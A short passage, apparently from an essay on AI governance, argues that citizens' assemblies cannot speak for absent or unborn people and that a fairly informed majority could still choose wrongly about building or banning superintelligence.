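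An assembly also can't speak for people who aren't part of it. Superintelligence would affect people in countries that hold no assembly, patients who don't yet know they will fall ill, and people not yet born. Someone would have to argue on their behalf and guess at their interests, much as Lukes's critics feared. Informed people who choose freely can also choose badly. If a majority voted after a fair hearing to build superintelligence and it killed everyone, or voted to ban it and millions died of diseases that could have been cured, the fair hearing would mean only that the mistake was their own.
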